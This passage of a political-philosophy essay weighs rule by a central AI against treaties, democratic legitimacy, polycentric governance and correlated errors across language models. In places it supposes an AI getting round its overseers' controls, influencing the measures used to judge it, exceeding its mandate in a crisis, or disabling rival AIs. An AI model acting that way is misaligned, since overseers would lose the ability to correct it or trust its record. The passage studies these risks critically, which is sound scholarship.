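The 8.6 per cent limit applies if the alternative to the AI is doing nothing, but states can also sign treaties and inspect one another. If treaties halved each actor's risk without creating a new danger, the yearly risk would fall from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, and the AI would have to keep its own risk below 3.9 per cent to do better. If treaties limited a dangerous technology to 100 actors instead of 1,000, the yearly risk would fall to 1 per cent, which matches the protection the AI gave in the original example without any chance of the AI failing.

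Inspection can also make restraint the better choice for both sides in the arms race described earlier. A state that can see whether its rival is building the weapon can promise not to build it for as long as the rival doesn't. A state that then built it in secret would gain a brief advantage, followed by years of costly competition. This works only if the inspectors would notice cheating in time.

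The record of treaties is mixed. Bostrom partly credits them with limiting nuclear weapons to nine states, and he notes that the Montreal Protocol led countries to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But he regards nuclear disarmament as a failure of cooperation. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, and getting rid of most of their weapons could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited progress. He may be a little too gloomy, since the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads at its peak to roughly 12,000, though that is still enough to destroy many countries. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports his view better, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast weapons programme after signing it.

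Inspection works best when a weapon needs something rare and easy to detect, such as enriched uranium. Advanced AI may be similar in that it depends on chips from a limited number of factories. Turchin and colleagues estimate that there are around 200 of these factories, though they caution that the world may already have enough computers to build a dangerous system. Inspection would do little against a bomb made of glass and batteries. The case for a central AI is therefore strongest for technologies that anyone could build from common materials, a possibility Hanson doubts.

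Turchin and colleagues sort the ways of making all AI on Earth safe into four groups: preventing advanced AI altogether, letting one AI stop any others from appearing, relying on a network of AIs to police one another, and merging humans with AI. The Nanny belongs to the second group. A treaty banning dangerous AI belongs to the first, and they think it would need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but with faster and tighter controls. The agency would have to be able to use force to be effective, which would make it in practice a world government for AI. Treaties strong enough to replace the Nanny might therefore also require countries to give up some sovereignty, although a human agency with one task would have much less power than a machine that also ran factories and watched every street.

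Turchin and colleagues do not choose the Nanny as the best option. They say that other options, such as teams of humans and AI or collections of specialised AI services, might spread more ethically, and that the final choice depends on unknowns such as how fast AI progresses.

Someone would also have to put the Nanny in power. Goertzel accepted that this would require either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party installing the system without asking the rest. To cooperate, states that cannot agree on inspections of each other's laboratories would have to accept a common ruler. Supporters can reply that states would have to agree only once, whereas treaties require a new negotiation for every danger. A disaster could also change governments' minds, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But Bostrom warns that a new weapon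 might leave only days between the first warning and the catastrophe, and nobody could build a reliable system in that time.

The other route could cause the war it was supposed to prevent. Turchin and colleagues point out that if an American AI shut down a Chinese one, China could treat this as an act of war. A state that expected such an attack might strike first, even with nuclear weapons, before its rival's AI was ready. These risks arise before the AI has prevented any catastrophe, so the comparison with treaties should include them, even though the yearly figures leave them out.

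### What Goertzel and Torres argued later

The Nanny was meant to slow the development of the most advanced AI and put one system in charge, but Goertzel has since moved away from both aims. In an interview with TechRadar, he objected to any one party controlling AI when AGI is achieved, because that party would shape it around its own narrow interests. He preferred to develop it like the internet or Linux, which no single owner directs. He now leads SingularityNET, a project for decentralised AI, and he argued for faster development in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

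He has kept more of his original reasoning than this suggests. He told Shapira that beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself, and a similar fear was behind the Nanny. Even in 2011 he wanted the Nanny to be built through an open, international and democratic process, and he described his article as a "call to brains" to think about the idea and its alternatives.

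Torres's views changed more sharply. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), Torres recalls spending about a decade promoting longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a leading moral priority. By the end of 2019, the year the supersingleton chapter appeared, Torres had come to see it as bad philosophy that people could use to justify extreme actions. Torres treats Bostrom's discussion of global surveillance as an early warning sign of that danger. The essay does not mention the supersingleton, but in it Torres rejects the movement and much of the thinking that led to the proposal.

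## The argument that no superior intelligence has a right to rule

Even if Goertzel's AI Nanny prevented every war and epidemic for 200 years, was never misused, and gave up power on time, some philosophers would still say that it had no right to govern. Their concern is legitimacy, the right to rule rather than the ability to rule well. Fair treatment doesn't create that right, since a kidnapper who treats all his hostages equally well still has no right to hold them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts legitimacy before fairness because people have to settle whether a system should have power over them before they ask how it should use that power.

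### Knowing best and being in charge

David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this makes them the boss. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argued this against the economist Bryan Caplan, who trusted economists' judgement of policy more than voters'. Estlund applied the same reasoning to Catholics. If whoever knows best may make and enforce the law, then Catholics have a right to rule as long as Catholicism is true, and if they were powerful enough, they would not need anyone else to agree that it is true.

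Estlund argues in *Why Not Epistocracy* that rulers must be able to justify their power in terms that survive every "qualified" objection. A mistaken objection can still qualify, but society can ignore a man who objects only because he isn't king. Estlund considers John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. The plan could make decisions worse if the people who sought education also happened to be more racist, even though education itself probably helps people govern. Citizens could reasonably worry about such a flaw before anyone had found one.

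A central AI would raise the same worry. A nurse in Lagos might reasonably suspect that a system built in California and trained mostly on English text misjudges Nigeria in ways nobody has measured, even if she turned out to be wrong.

Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities also boss people around, and do it without even knowing better. If a panel of economists blocked a popular tariff, it would stop the majority from bossing consumers. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that a ruling majority is also a boss, but said some bosses can be legitimate. Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would be fatal to democracy and every other plausible form of government. A democrat can answer that equal votes at least don't require anyone to accept that a neighbour is wiser.

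An AI might also prove its superiority in a way that no social class could. If its published forecasts beat those of every human team for 30 years, doubting its skill might become as unreasonable as doubting that education helps. Estlund notes that even Aristotle, who usually preferred the judgement of many people, made an exception for someone so much wiser that consulting others would only do harm. But a record of forecasts mainly shows that the AI can predict what will happen. Even if it predicted exactly how a carbon price would affect Indian farmers and German commuters, people could still reasonably disagree about who should pay.

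### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by people who supposedly know best "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's ideal city. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises the argument that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could have in practice, and that no identifiable group has ever shown the necessary competence.

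A superintelligence might have the knowledge to rule, but its virtue would be harder to establish because people would have to find out what it was really aiming at. If it proved to have both, critics would need an argument that does not depend on the ruler's faults. Dahl argued, for example, that people develop morally by taking responsibility for the decisions they share. Donahue's similar objection about shared moral achievement would apply even to an AI that was always right.

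If an AI had abolished slavery everywhere in 1700, nobody would have formed abolitionist societies or changed their neighbours' minds, and humanity would have lost a moral achievement. But the people who were enslaved after 1700 would surely have preferred the AI. Learning from mistakes is worth much less when other people suffer for them, so this objection is strongest for low-stakes decisions, such as how a town uses its park, and weakest for the catastrophes that supporters of a central AI most want to prevent.

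### Reasons that citizens can follow

The philosopher John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only if rulers use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Rulers therefore owe citizens reasons they can understand and assess. A minister who raises the pension age can explain that people live longer and the fund is running out, and a voter can dispute either claim. An AI might reach the same decision through millions of interactions that no voter could follow.

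Rost separates two ways this can happen. A system is opaque if people lack the access or tools to see its reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime, but required warnings about its limits. COMPAS was opaque because its developer kept the method a trade secret, although people could have understood it. A system is incomprehensible if people could see every step and still not follow the reasoning. Better tools can reduce opacity, but they would not make incomprehensible reasoning understandable to people.

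The best reply is that citizens need to endorse the arrangement but not every decision made under it. Few voters could work out the right interest rate, but many can understand why a country would want an independent central bank. A treaty might similarly give an AI one narrow task, published goals and an end date. Rost answers that legislators, with help from their own economists, can tell whether a central bank is doing its job, but they might not be able to tell whether a superintelligence is.

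Other philosophers disagree about how much the obscurity itself matters. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, adapts Estlund's argument to algorithms and concludes that they threaten the legitimacy of public decisions. He doubts that either resisting or accommodating them would work without sacrificing other things people value. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties as an official does, so critics need new grounds for their objection. They could start with the duties of the people who installed it.

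### The kind master

The republican tradition that the philosopher Philip Pettit revived defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody holds unchecked power to interfere with you, even if they never use it. A slave whose kind master has not beaten him or given him an order for years is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A perfectly benevolent AI would likewise dominate people if they could not effectively challenge and control it.

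Supporters can reply that people already live under many masters. A small country may depend on the goodwill of a large neighbour, and an AI that stopped invasions would free it from that dependence. That would be a gain, but the country could look for allies against its neighbour, and it would have none against an AI that governed everyone.

A constitution could also give people the power to overrule the AI. Rost doubts that a formal power is enough. The European Union allows national parliaments to object to draft laws on matters they think should be left to individual countries, and if enough of them object, the European Commission must review the draft. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a regulation on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments. The parliaments' objection might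 have achieved nothing if governments had supported the regulation. People overseeing a superintelligence would need the practical ability to resist it as well as the legal right.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory is more promising for supporters of AI rule, because it doesn't require people to understand the ruler's reasoning. Raz revises and defends this theory, which he calls the service conception, in *The Problem of Authority*. *The Service Conception* states its central condition, that an authority's commands must help people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would without its guidance. For example, parents already have a reason to give a sick child the right dose of medicine. If following a medical authority helps them do so, it has a claim to their obedience, even if they know no chemistry.

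Suppose a parent would choose the right dose 70 times in 100 alone and 98 times with an AI's guidance. The AI then passes Raz's test for this parent, but not for a children's pharmacist who would be right 99 times alone. Authority under Raz's theory therefore covers particular people on particular subjects, whereas a government claims authority over everyone on almost everything. *Authority and Expertise* uses this difference to argue against rule by experts. In a society with many different values, citizens may have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or may have reason to obey different ones, and in either case no single expert gains general authority.

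Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets the test. Placani explains and criticises this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The natural evidence for an AI would be its track record, but Rost argues that the AI would change the world so much that nobody could easily tell what would have happened without it. Rost adds that the AI could also anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it.

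The AI's record would be even harder to judge under a world government because people would have no other country to compare it with, as Bostrom warned about a singleton. Raz's theory could support an AI that recommends drug doses or directs air traffic, where people can count the errors, but it gives much weaker support to a central AI.

### Sætra's magical decision box

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) is the fullest defence of AI rule against these objections. Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People tell it their goals and limits, and it produces policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

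Sætra argues that they should, from three premises. Politics should first identify a society's fundamental values and judge policies by them. The society should then adopt the best policies by that standard. Finally, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies in certain scientific, technical and economic areas. He assumes the last premise for the sake of argument, and says that no AI could yet support a full technocracy of this kind. He then answers five objections:

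- **People need to take part in politics to flourish.** Most citizens take little part now. If politics dealt only with basic values, more of them might understand it and join in.
- **People will not see a government as legitimate if they have no part in it.** They would still choose the society's goals, and could help to design the algorithms.
- **Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing.** Taken literally, this would also rule out self-driving cars and even automatic brakes.
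- **Nobody would understand the decisions.** Politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and can judge them by results.
- **Nobody would be responsible.** The law could hold the system's producers responsible, or a human council that supervised it.

These answers depend on a clean division between goals, which people would choose, and means, which they would leave to the AI. But a society that agrees to reduce poverty can do it by taxing inheritance, cutting pensions or admitting more foreign workers. Each method hurts different people, and few of them would see the choice as a technical detail. Sætra himself says that technical questions are also political. Each of these choices that people keep for themselves leaves less for the AI to decide.

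The defence also requires that people control the fundamental goals, monitor the system for bias and unintended effects, and have a backup in case it fails or they want to use it less. Such a system is closer to a civil service under human direction than to Goertzel's Nanny. Sætra leaves bias, discrimination and liberty for others to examine. He later sounded more cautious, suggesting in Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra* that societies should be wary of going "all out" on technocracy.

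### Punishing a minister or repairing a machine

McEvoy offers a different answer to the objection about responsibility. Voters may enjoy punishing a politician for a disastrous decision, but the punishment does little for the people who were harmed. An AI can learn from a bad result, and engineers can then correct every copy of it. Because politicians often repeat old mistakes, McEvoy thinks recalibrating the AI would serve the public better than punishing them.

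The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose scheme Rost uses, divides accountability into openness, a duty to answer, and sanctions. England's 2020 exam formula shows why repair can't replace all three. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. The exam regulator published its method, so outsiders could see that the formula favoured small classes, which are common in private schools. Ministers had to defend the results in public. Within days the government restored the teachers' grades, and the head of the regulator soon resigned.

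The formula kept national results close to those of earlier years, as its designers intended, so an automatic system of error correction would have found little to correct. Pupils and parents had to establish that the result was wrong, and they could do so only because they could see what the formula did and demand an explanation. McEvoy is more persuasive about sanctions, since the resignation did not improve anyone's grades. But the risk of losing office gives the next minister a reason to test a formula before using it, and voting a government out takes power away from people who have misused it.

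In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because a bureaucracy treats an AI as if it might be to blame. They think this results from how people design the institution and is not inevitable. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt wants people to remain the final judges in the core functions of the state and to answer for decisions they make on an algorithm's advice.

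Putting an official's name on each decision is not enough. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* describes a case in Poland where an AI recommended how to divide resources to maximise employment. Officials were supposed to revise its advice but questioned less than 1 per cent of it. The advice may have been good, or the officials may have lacked the time or confidence to disagree. If they did, they would have taken the blame for decisions they barely made.

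### Rost's six tests

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, combines these arguments into six tests. Rost imagines a single superintelligence ruling under favourable conditions. It has a limited task and at least tries to carry it out, people can legally override it, and they must renew its mandate regularly.

| Test | What it asks | What goes wrong | What might help |
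|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the AI have a right to rule? | Citizens can't assess its reasons | A new theory of legitimacy |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand answers and impose sanctions? | Overseers can't judge its answers | Better tools for interpreting AI |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It may be able to get round their controls | Technical progress |
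| Non-domination | Can people challenge and control it? | It has unchecked power to interfere | A new theory of control |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Its task keeps growing | Legal limits with independent reviewers |
| Resilience | Can government survive its failure? | One failure affects everything | Several AIs that check one another |

Rost finds structural failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience that any version of this arrangement would share. Better design might fix the last two. Subsidiarity fails partly because the AI's success could tempt parliaments to give it more power. If it prevented an epidemic, they might vote to give it control of hospitals, then food safety, then farming. Each vote would be democratic, but together they could leave the parliaments with little to do. The AI could also exceed its mandate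 in a crisis, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked.

Rost thinks the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would also stop working as separate safeguards, because people who can't understand an AI can't assess its reasons, judge its performance or challenge its decisions. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether prices are stable and appoint someone else. If three such checks each miss one abuse in five, independently of one another, only 1 abuse in 125 gets past all three. But if all three depend on the same ability to understand the ruler, they may all miss the same abuses, and 1 in 5 gets through.

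The tests may be biased against a superintelligence, because they come from democratic theory and Rost applies them to a ruler that by definition thinks far beyond human ability. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same tests, and that central banks largely pass the one on accountability. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could pass them. The analysis is more useful as a warning about what follows if people can't understand their ruler. Rost accepts that the legitimacy problem might have a technical solution if the AI's reasoning were only opaque, and not beyond human understanding.

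### What people say they would accept

Public opinion depends heavily on how much power the AI would have. In a 2020 German experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but were more willing to accept an AI that supported human decision-makers. The same review describes a 2020 survey of 142 countries that found a divide between East and West in attitudes to AI in decision-making.

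The wording of the question also matters. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. In Europe, 51 per cent of respondents were in favour, as were 75 per cent in China, while 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. Because the question combined adding an AI lawmaker with cutting the number of politicians, some people may have said yes out of dissatisfaction with their parliament. The survey also took place before ChatGPT gave most people their first direct experience of such systems.

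A newer experiment suggests that AI can make people more willing to accept a decision without making it for them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that asked people about their experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display that showed those experiences beside predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants then faced decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. The study was small, and losing in an experiment matters much less than losing a pension. But it suggests that people care about being heard by others, and a more accurate ruler would not necessarily give them that.

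### Why acceptance does not give a right to rule

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* criticises theorists who treat legitimacy and public acceptance as the same thing. For centuries, many people accepted that kings ruled by divine right, but few democrats now think this acceptance gave kings a right to rule. Acceptance can come from fear, habit or false information. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, worries that it could come from awe. People don't check a calculator's multiplication, and they might come to trust a superintelligence in the same way. Uyar imagines an AI that has ended a world war and prevented a dozen others, and then names 100 people who must die tomorrow for the good of future generations. Even if the public trusted the AI and agreed, that would not give it a right to kill those 100 people.

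An institution can also be unpopular and still legitimate, since a court may rightly protect a minority that most voters dislike. Polls matter more as a practical guide, because a government that people reject has to rely on force. Consent might also carry moral weight if people understood what they were agreeing to and could withdraw it later, but a poll about an imaginary AI meets neither condition.

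Researchers could test some of the disagreement by inserting deliberate errors into an AI's recommendations and counting how many the responsible officials caught. If officials caught nearly all of them, even when the AI knew far more than they did, Rost's claim that the checks fail together would look weaker. If they approved almost everything, as the Polish officials did, supporters would have less reason to rely on human oversight, including the kind Sætra requires.

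Pettit's followers would want to see people use their control. If a parliament overruled an AI's decision and the parliament's choice stood, that would persuade them more than another year of accurate forecasts. Estlund's objection would weaken if people with very different religions and politics examined the same system and found no reasonable grounds to doubt its judgement. Evidence of accuracy would not change Donahue's view.

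## The argument for many decision-makers instead of one

Some critics of a central AI would object just as strongly to a single human planner. They think people make better collective decisions when many of them decide separately, compare the results and correct one another. Unlike the objection that no AI has a right to rule, this is largely a claim about what works, so evidence could show it is wrong.

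### Intelligence without a centre

Heylighen describes the global brain as the network of all people and their computers, and he expects it to become far more intelligent than any machine within it. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he argued that an AI could not reach superhuman intelligence by improving itself in isolation, because intelligence depends on constant contact with the outside world. In *Return to Eden?* (2013), he predicted that the network would probably be able to solve almost any human problem within a few decades.

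Heylighen updated the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). Language models became so capable by absorbing what billions of people had already observed, tested and written down. To learn much more, they need new observations, which someone has to collect by, for example, drilling ice cores or running vaccine trials. Extra computing power helps greatly with chess or mathematical proofs, but less with societies or markets, where much of the information needed to predict accurately doesn't exist. He therefore expects people and AI to work together and make up for each other's limitations.

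Heylighen also points out that a brain makes decisions through many processes that sometimes support each other and sometimes compete, with no little person inside giving orders. But a brain's cells all depend on the same body to survive, while a coal exporter and the residents of a sinking island want different things from climate policy.

His argument is strong against an AI that reasons in a data centre without constantly taking in new information, but weaker against systems like Goertzel's AI Nanny or Asimov's Multivac, which would constantly collect it from all over the world. One system could collect knowledge from everyone and still make every decision itself, so critics need a separate reason to divide decisions among many decision-makers.

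### Why different minds help

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for many decision-makers in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013), using the film *12 Angry Men* as an example. In the film, a jury is about to convict a teenager of stabbing his father. A juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade and sees that the wound doesn't fit. Another notices that a witness has marks on her nose from glasses, which she was probably not wearing when she looked out of her window at night. Neither man is especially clever, but each knows or notices something the others have missed.

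Landemore draws on a mathematical model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. Each person in the model improves a proposed solution until they get stuck, then passes it to someone who may be able to improve it further. The best individual problem-solvers tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places. A randomly chosen group can do better because its members get stuck in different places. For example, ten traffic engineers might all try to speed up a bus route by retiming the lights, while a driver knows that the delay comes from passengers paying in cash at one stop.

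This result holds only if the problem is too hard for any one person to solve every time, everyone has some relevant ability, and everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem follows almost trivially from its assumptions and tells us little about real groups. The need for agreement also limits its use in politics, because citizens often disagree about what a policy should achieve, whereas jurors all want to know whether the defendant did it.

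Landemore concludes that a society should include everyone in its decisions, because nobody can know in advance whose perspective the next problem will need. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) makes a related argument but doesn't test it in an experiment. It argues that one person may see a safety risk where another sees a threat to civil rights, and that a society that treats such differences as noise may lose the ability to notice some of its errors.

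A supporter of a central AI could reply that a model trained on the writing of millions of people already contains their perspectives. It may well have learned about switchblades. But it can only learn what people have recorded, and it also has to identify when an unusual fact matters.

### Many centres of authority

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric systems, in which many overlapping authorities act independently but adjust to one another. In the 1970s, when American reformers wanted to merge small police forces into large ones, Ostrom and her colleagues found that the best size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized forces generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale.

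She later argued that cities, regions and countries should start cutting emissions without waiting for a world treaty, partly because they could learn from each other's attempts. The European Union's carbon market shows how this can limit the damage from a mistake. When the market opened in 2005, governments handed out too many permits to pollute, and by 2007 a permit from that first period cost almost nothing. The EU later tightened its rules, and California set a minimum price when it designed its own market. A world authority could have made the same mistake everywhere at once, leaving no other market to learn from.

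Comparing policies works less well when the harm from a policy appears elsewhere or much later. A country with a lax climate policy can look more successful than its neighbours for decades. The physicist Dirk Helbing favours many decision-makers for a different reason. He argues that a single planner would have to optimise for a single goal.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument against central planning in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". It can be set out in five steps:

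1. A good economic plan depends on countless facts about what people need, what they can produce and what they could use instead.
2. Millions of people each know a few of these facts. A shipping agent knows that a steamer will leave half empty on Thursday, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle.
3. Many of the facts change daily, and some are hard to put into words. Statistics leave them out, because they add together things that differ in place, quality or timing.
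4. A planner who relies on statistics will miss these facts, so the people on the spot should make many of the decisions.
5. Those people know little about the rest of the economy, but prices tell them most of what they need to know about it.

Hayek's example was tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A food canner then uses less of it, and makers of substitutes produce more. None of them has to know why tin became scarce, and nobody has to survey every user and decide who should go without.

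In an essay published in 1967, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a computer could by then solve the planner's equations in less than a second. Supporters of planning have better evidence today. A large retailer can track millions of products and move them between warehouses without an internal market. A language model can also process the foreman's complaint in his own words, so nobody has to reduce it to a statistic first.

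But computing power doesn't give the foreman a reason to tell the truth. Soviet managers often understated how much their factories could produce, because planners set easier targets for factories that seemed less capable. A faster computer would still have relied on those false figures. An AI might detect some of these lies by comparing reports with electricity use or satellite images, but managers would learn what it was checking.

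Some facts also don't exist until people choose. A commuter may not know how much she would pay for a faster train until one starts running. An AI could estimate this from similar cities, as long as people there were still choosing freely. Even the large retailer plans using prices that other companies and customers have set.

Hayek's argument is weaker for some of the global problems that most concern supporters of a central AI. Without a tax or permit scheme, the price of coal leaves out the damage from warming, so buyers buy too much coal even if the price reflects every local fact about mining. A carbon tax corrects this with one central decision, and each steelmaker then uses local knowledge to decide how to respond. An AI that only set the tax would leave most economic decisions to people.

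### Planning by computer in Chile and the Soviet Union

Two governments tried to overcome the problem with the computers of their time. In Chile, Salvador Allende became president in 1970 and nationalised many companies, which his government struggled to manage. In 1971 officials invited Stafford Beer, a British specialist in management and cybernetics, to design what became Project Cybersyn. Factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a program looked for unusual changes. The system was less centralised than its futuristic control room suggests, because it was designed to alert the factory's own managers first and to pass a problem up to their superiors only if they failed to solve it in time.

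In October 1972, truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where they could get trucks and supplies, which helped them keep essential goods moving. This was the project's greatest success, and it came mainly from letting people exchange messages quickly. The control room never went into regular use. In September 1973, the armed forces overthrew Allende, and the new regime abandoned the project.

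The Soviet plan was much larger. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, began to promote a national computer network later known as OGAS. It would link a centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones in factories and offices, giving planners economic data almost as events happened. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the full version, and in October 1970 the Politburo refused to back it. The historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between ministries, which did not want to lose control to one another. The ministries built separate computer systems that often could not work together. Glushkov was still campaigning for OGAS shortly before he died in 1982.

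Neither project fairly tested Hayek's argument, because a coup ended one and the other never ran. But the fate of OGAS suggests that a central AI would meet resistance long before anyone could judge its plans. It would need data from ministries and companies whose power partly depends on keeping that data to themselves.

### The jury theorem

The case for many decision-makers also has a mathematical form, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In it, an odd number of people vote between two answers, one of which is correct. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains, the theorem assumes that the voters all have the same better-than-even chance of being right and that they vote independently. If so, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

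Suppose each judge is independently right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote is then right about 65 per cent of the time with three judges and 75 per cent with eleven. With 101 judges, at least 51 have to be right for the majority to be right. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives about 98 per cent.

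Now suppose that, half the time, all 101 judges copy one source that is right 60 per cent of the time. On those occasions they are no better than one judge. Their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60, or about 79 per cent, and adding another thousand judges could not raise it above 80 per cent.

The size of the majority would also be misleading if the judges copied one another, because their vote would always be unanimous but right only 60 per cent of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that a majority is right, based on its margin, when the votes are independent. If the same judges voted independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a vote of 56 to 45 would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

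If 101 finance ministries all asked the same model about carbon prices, they would be like the judges who copy. Copying can be the better choice if the source is accurate enough. A source that was right 99 per cent of the time would beat even the 101 independent judges, and one that was right 90 per cent of the time would easily beat eleven of them. But when the shared source was wrong, every ministry would make the same mistake at the same time.

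The theorem also implies that a large group can be less accurate than its members. If each judge were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 judges would be right about 2 per cent of the time. This is why critics of democracy pay so much attention to mistakes that most voters share.

### When AI systems make the same mistakes

Consulting several models instead of one would not fully solve the copying problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

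In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. A majority of the models was right 72 per cent of the time, lower than the roughly 94 per cent expected if they had made their errors independently.

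Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For these models *r* was 0.39, so nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Choosing only one model from each developer did not help. *Odds Law* (2026) uses the same formula to show that even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones.

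Panels of people in Kohli's study were equivalent to between four and six independent votes. This comparison may slightly favor people, because the same group of people supplied the correct answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with 15 models. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority often outvoted it. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

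| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* |
| How two sentences relate (first set) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | Kohli |
| How two sentences relate (second set) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | Kohli |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | Kohli |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | Kohli |

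A panel can still be useful even though the best single model matched or beat the majority on every task. On the first set of sentences, the nine models were right between 64 and 72 per cent of the time, and the majority did better than a typical member. The researchers knew which model was best because they had the correct answers. A government choosing a climate adviser doesn't have them, so a panel would give it some protection against choosing badly.

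Forecasts are closer to political decisions than grammar or law exams are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The three forecasts were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by Kohli's formula.

Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts. The measure also counts errors caused by events that nobody could have foreseen. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

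Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the shift could reflect people learning more about what would happen. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and people with less experience may be more willing to copy the models.

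Shared errors can also lead every decision-maker to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. Even when each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was an error. But a farmer whom one bank wrongly refuses can usually try another, which is little help if every bank's model makes the same error about that kind of farm.

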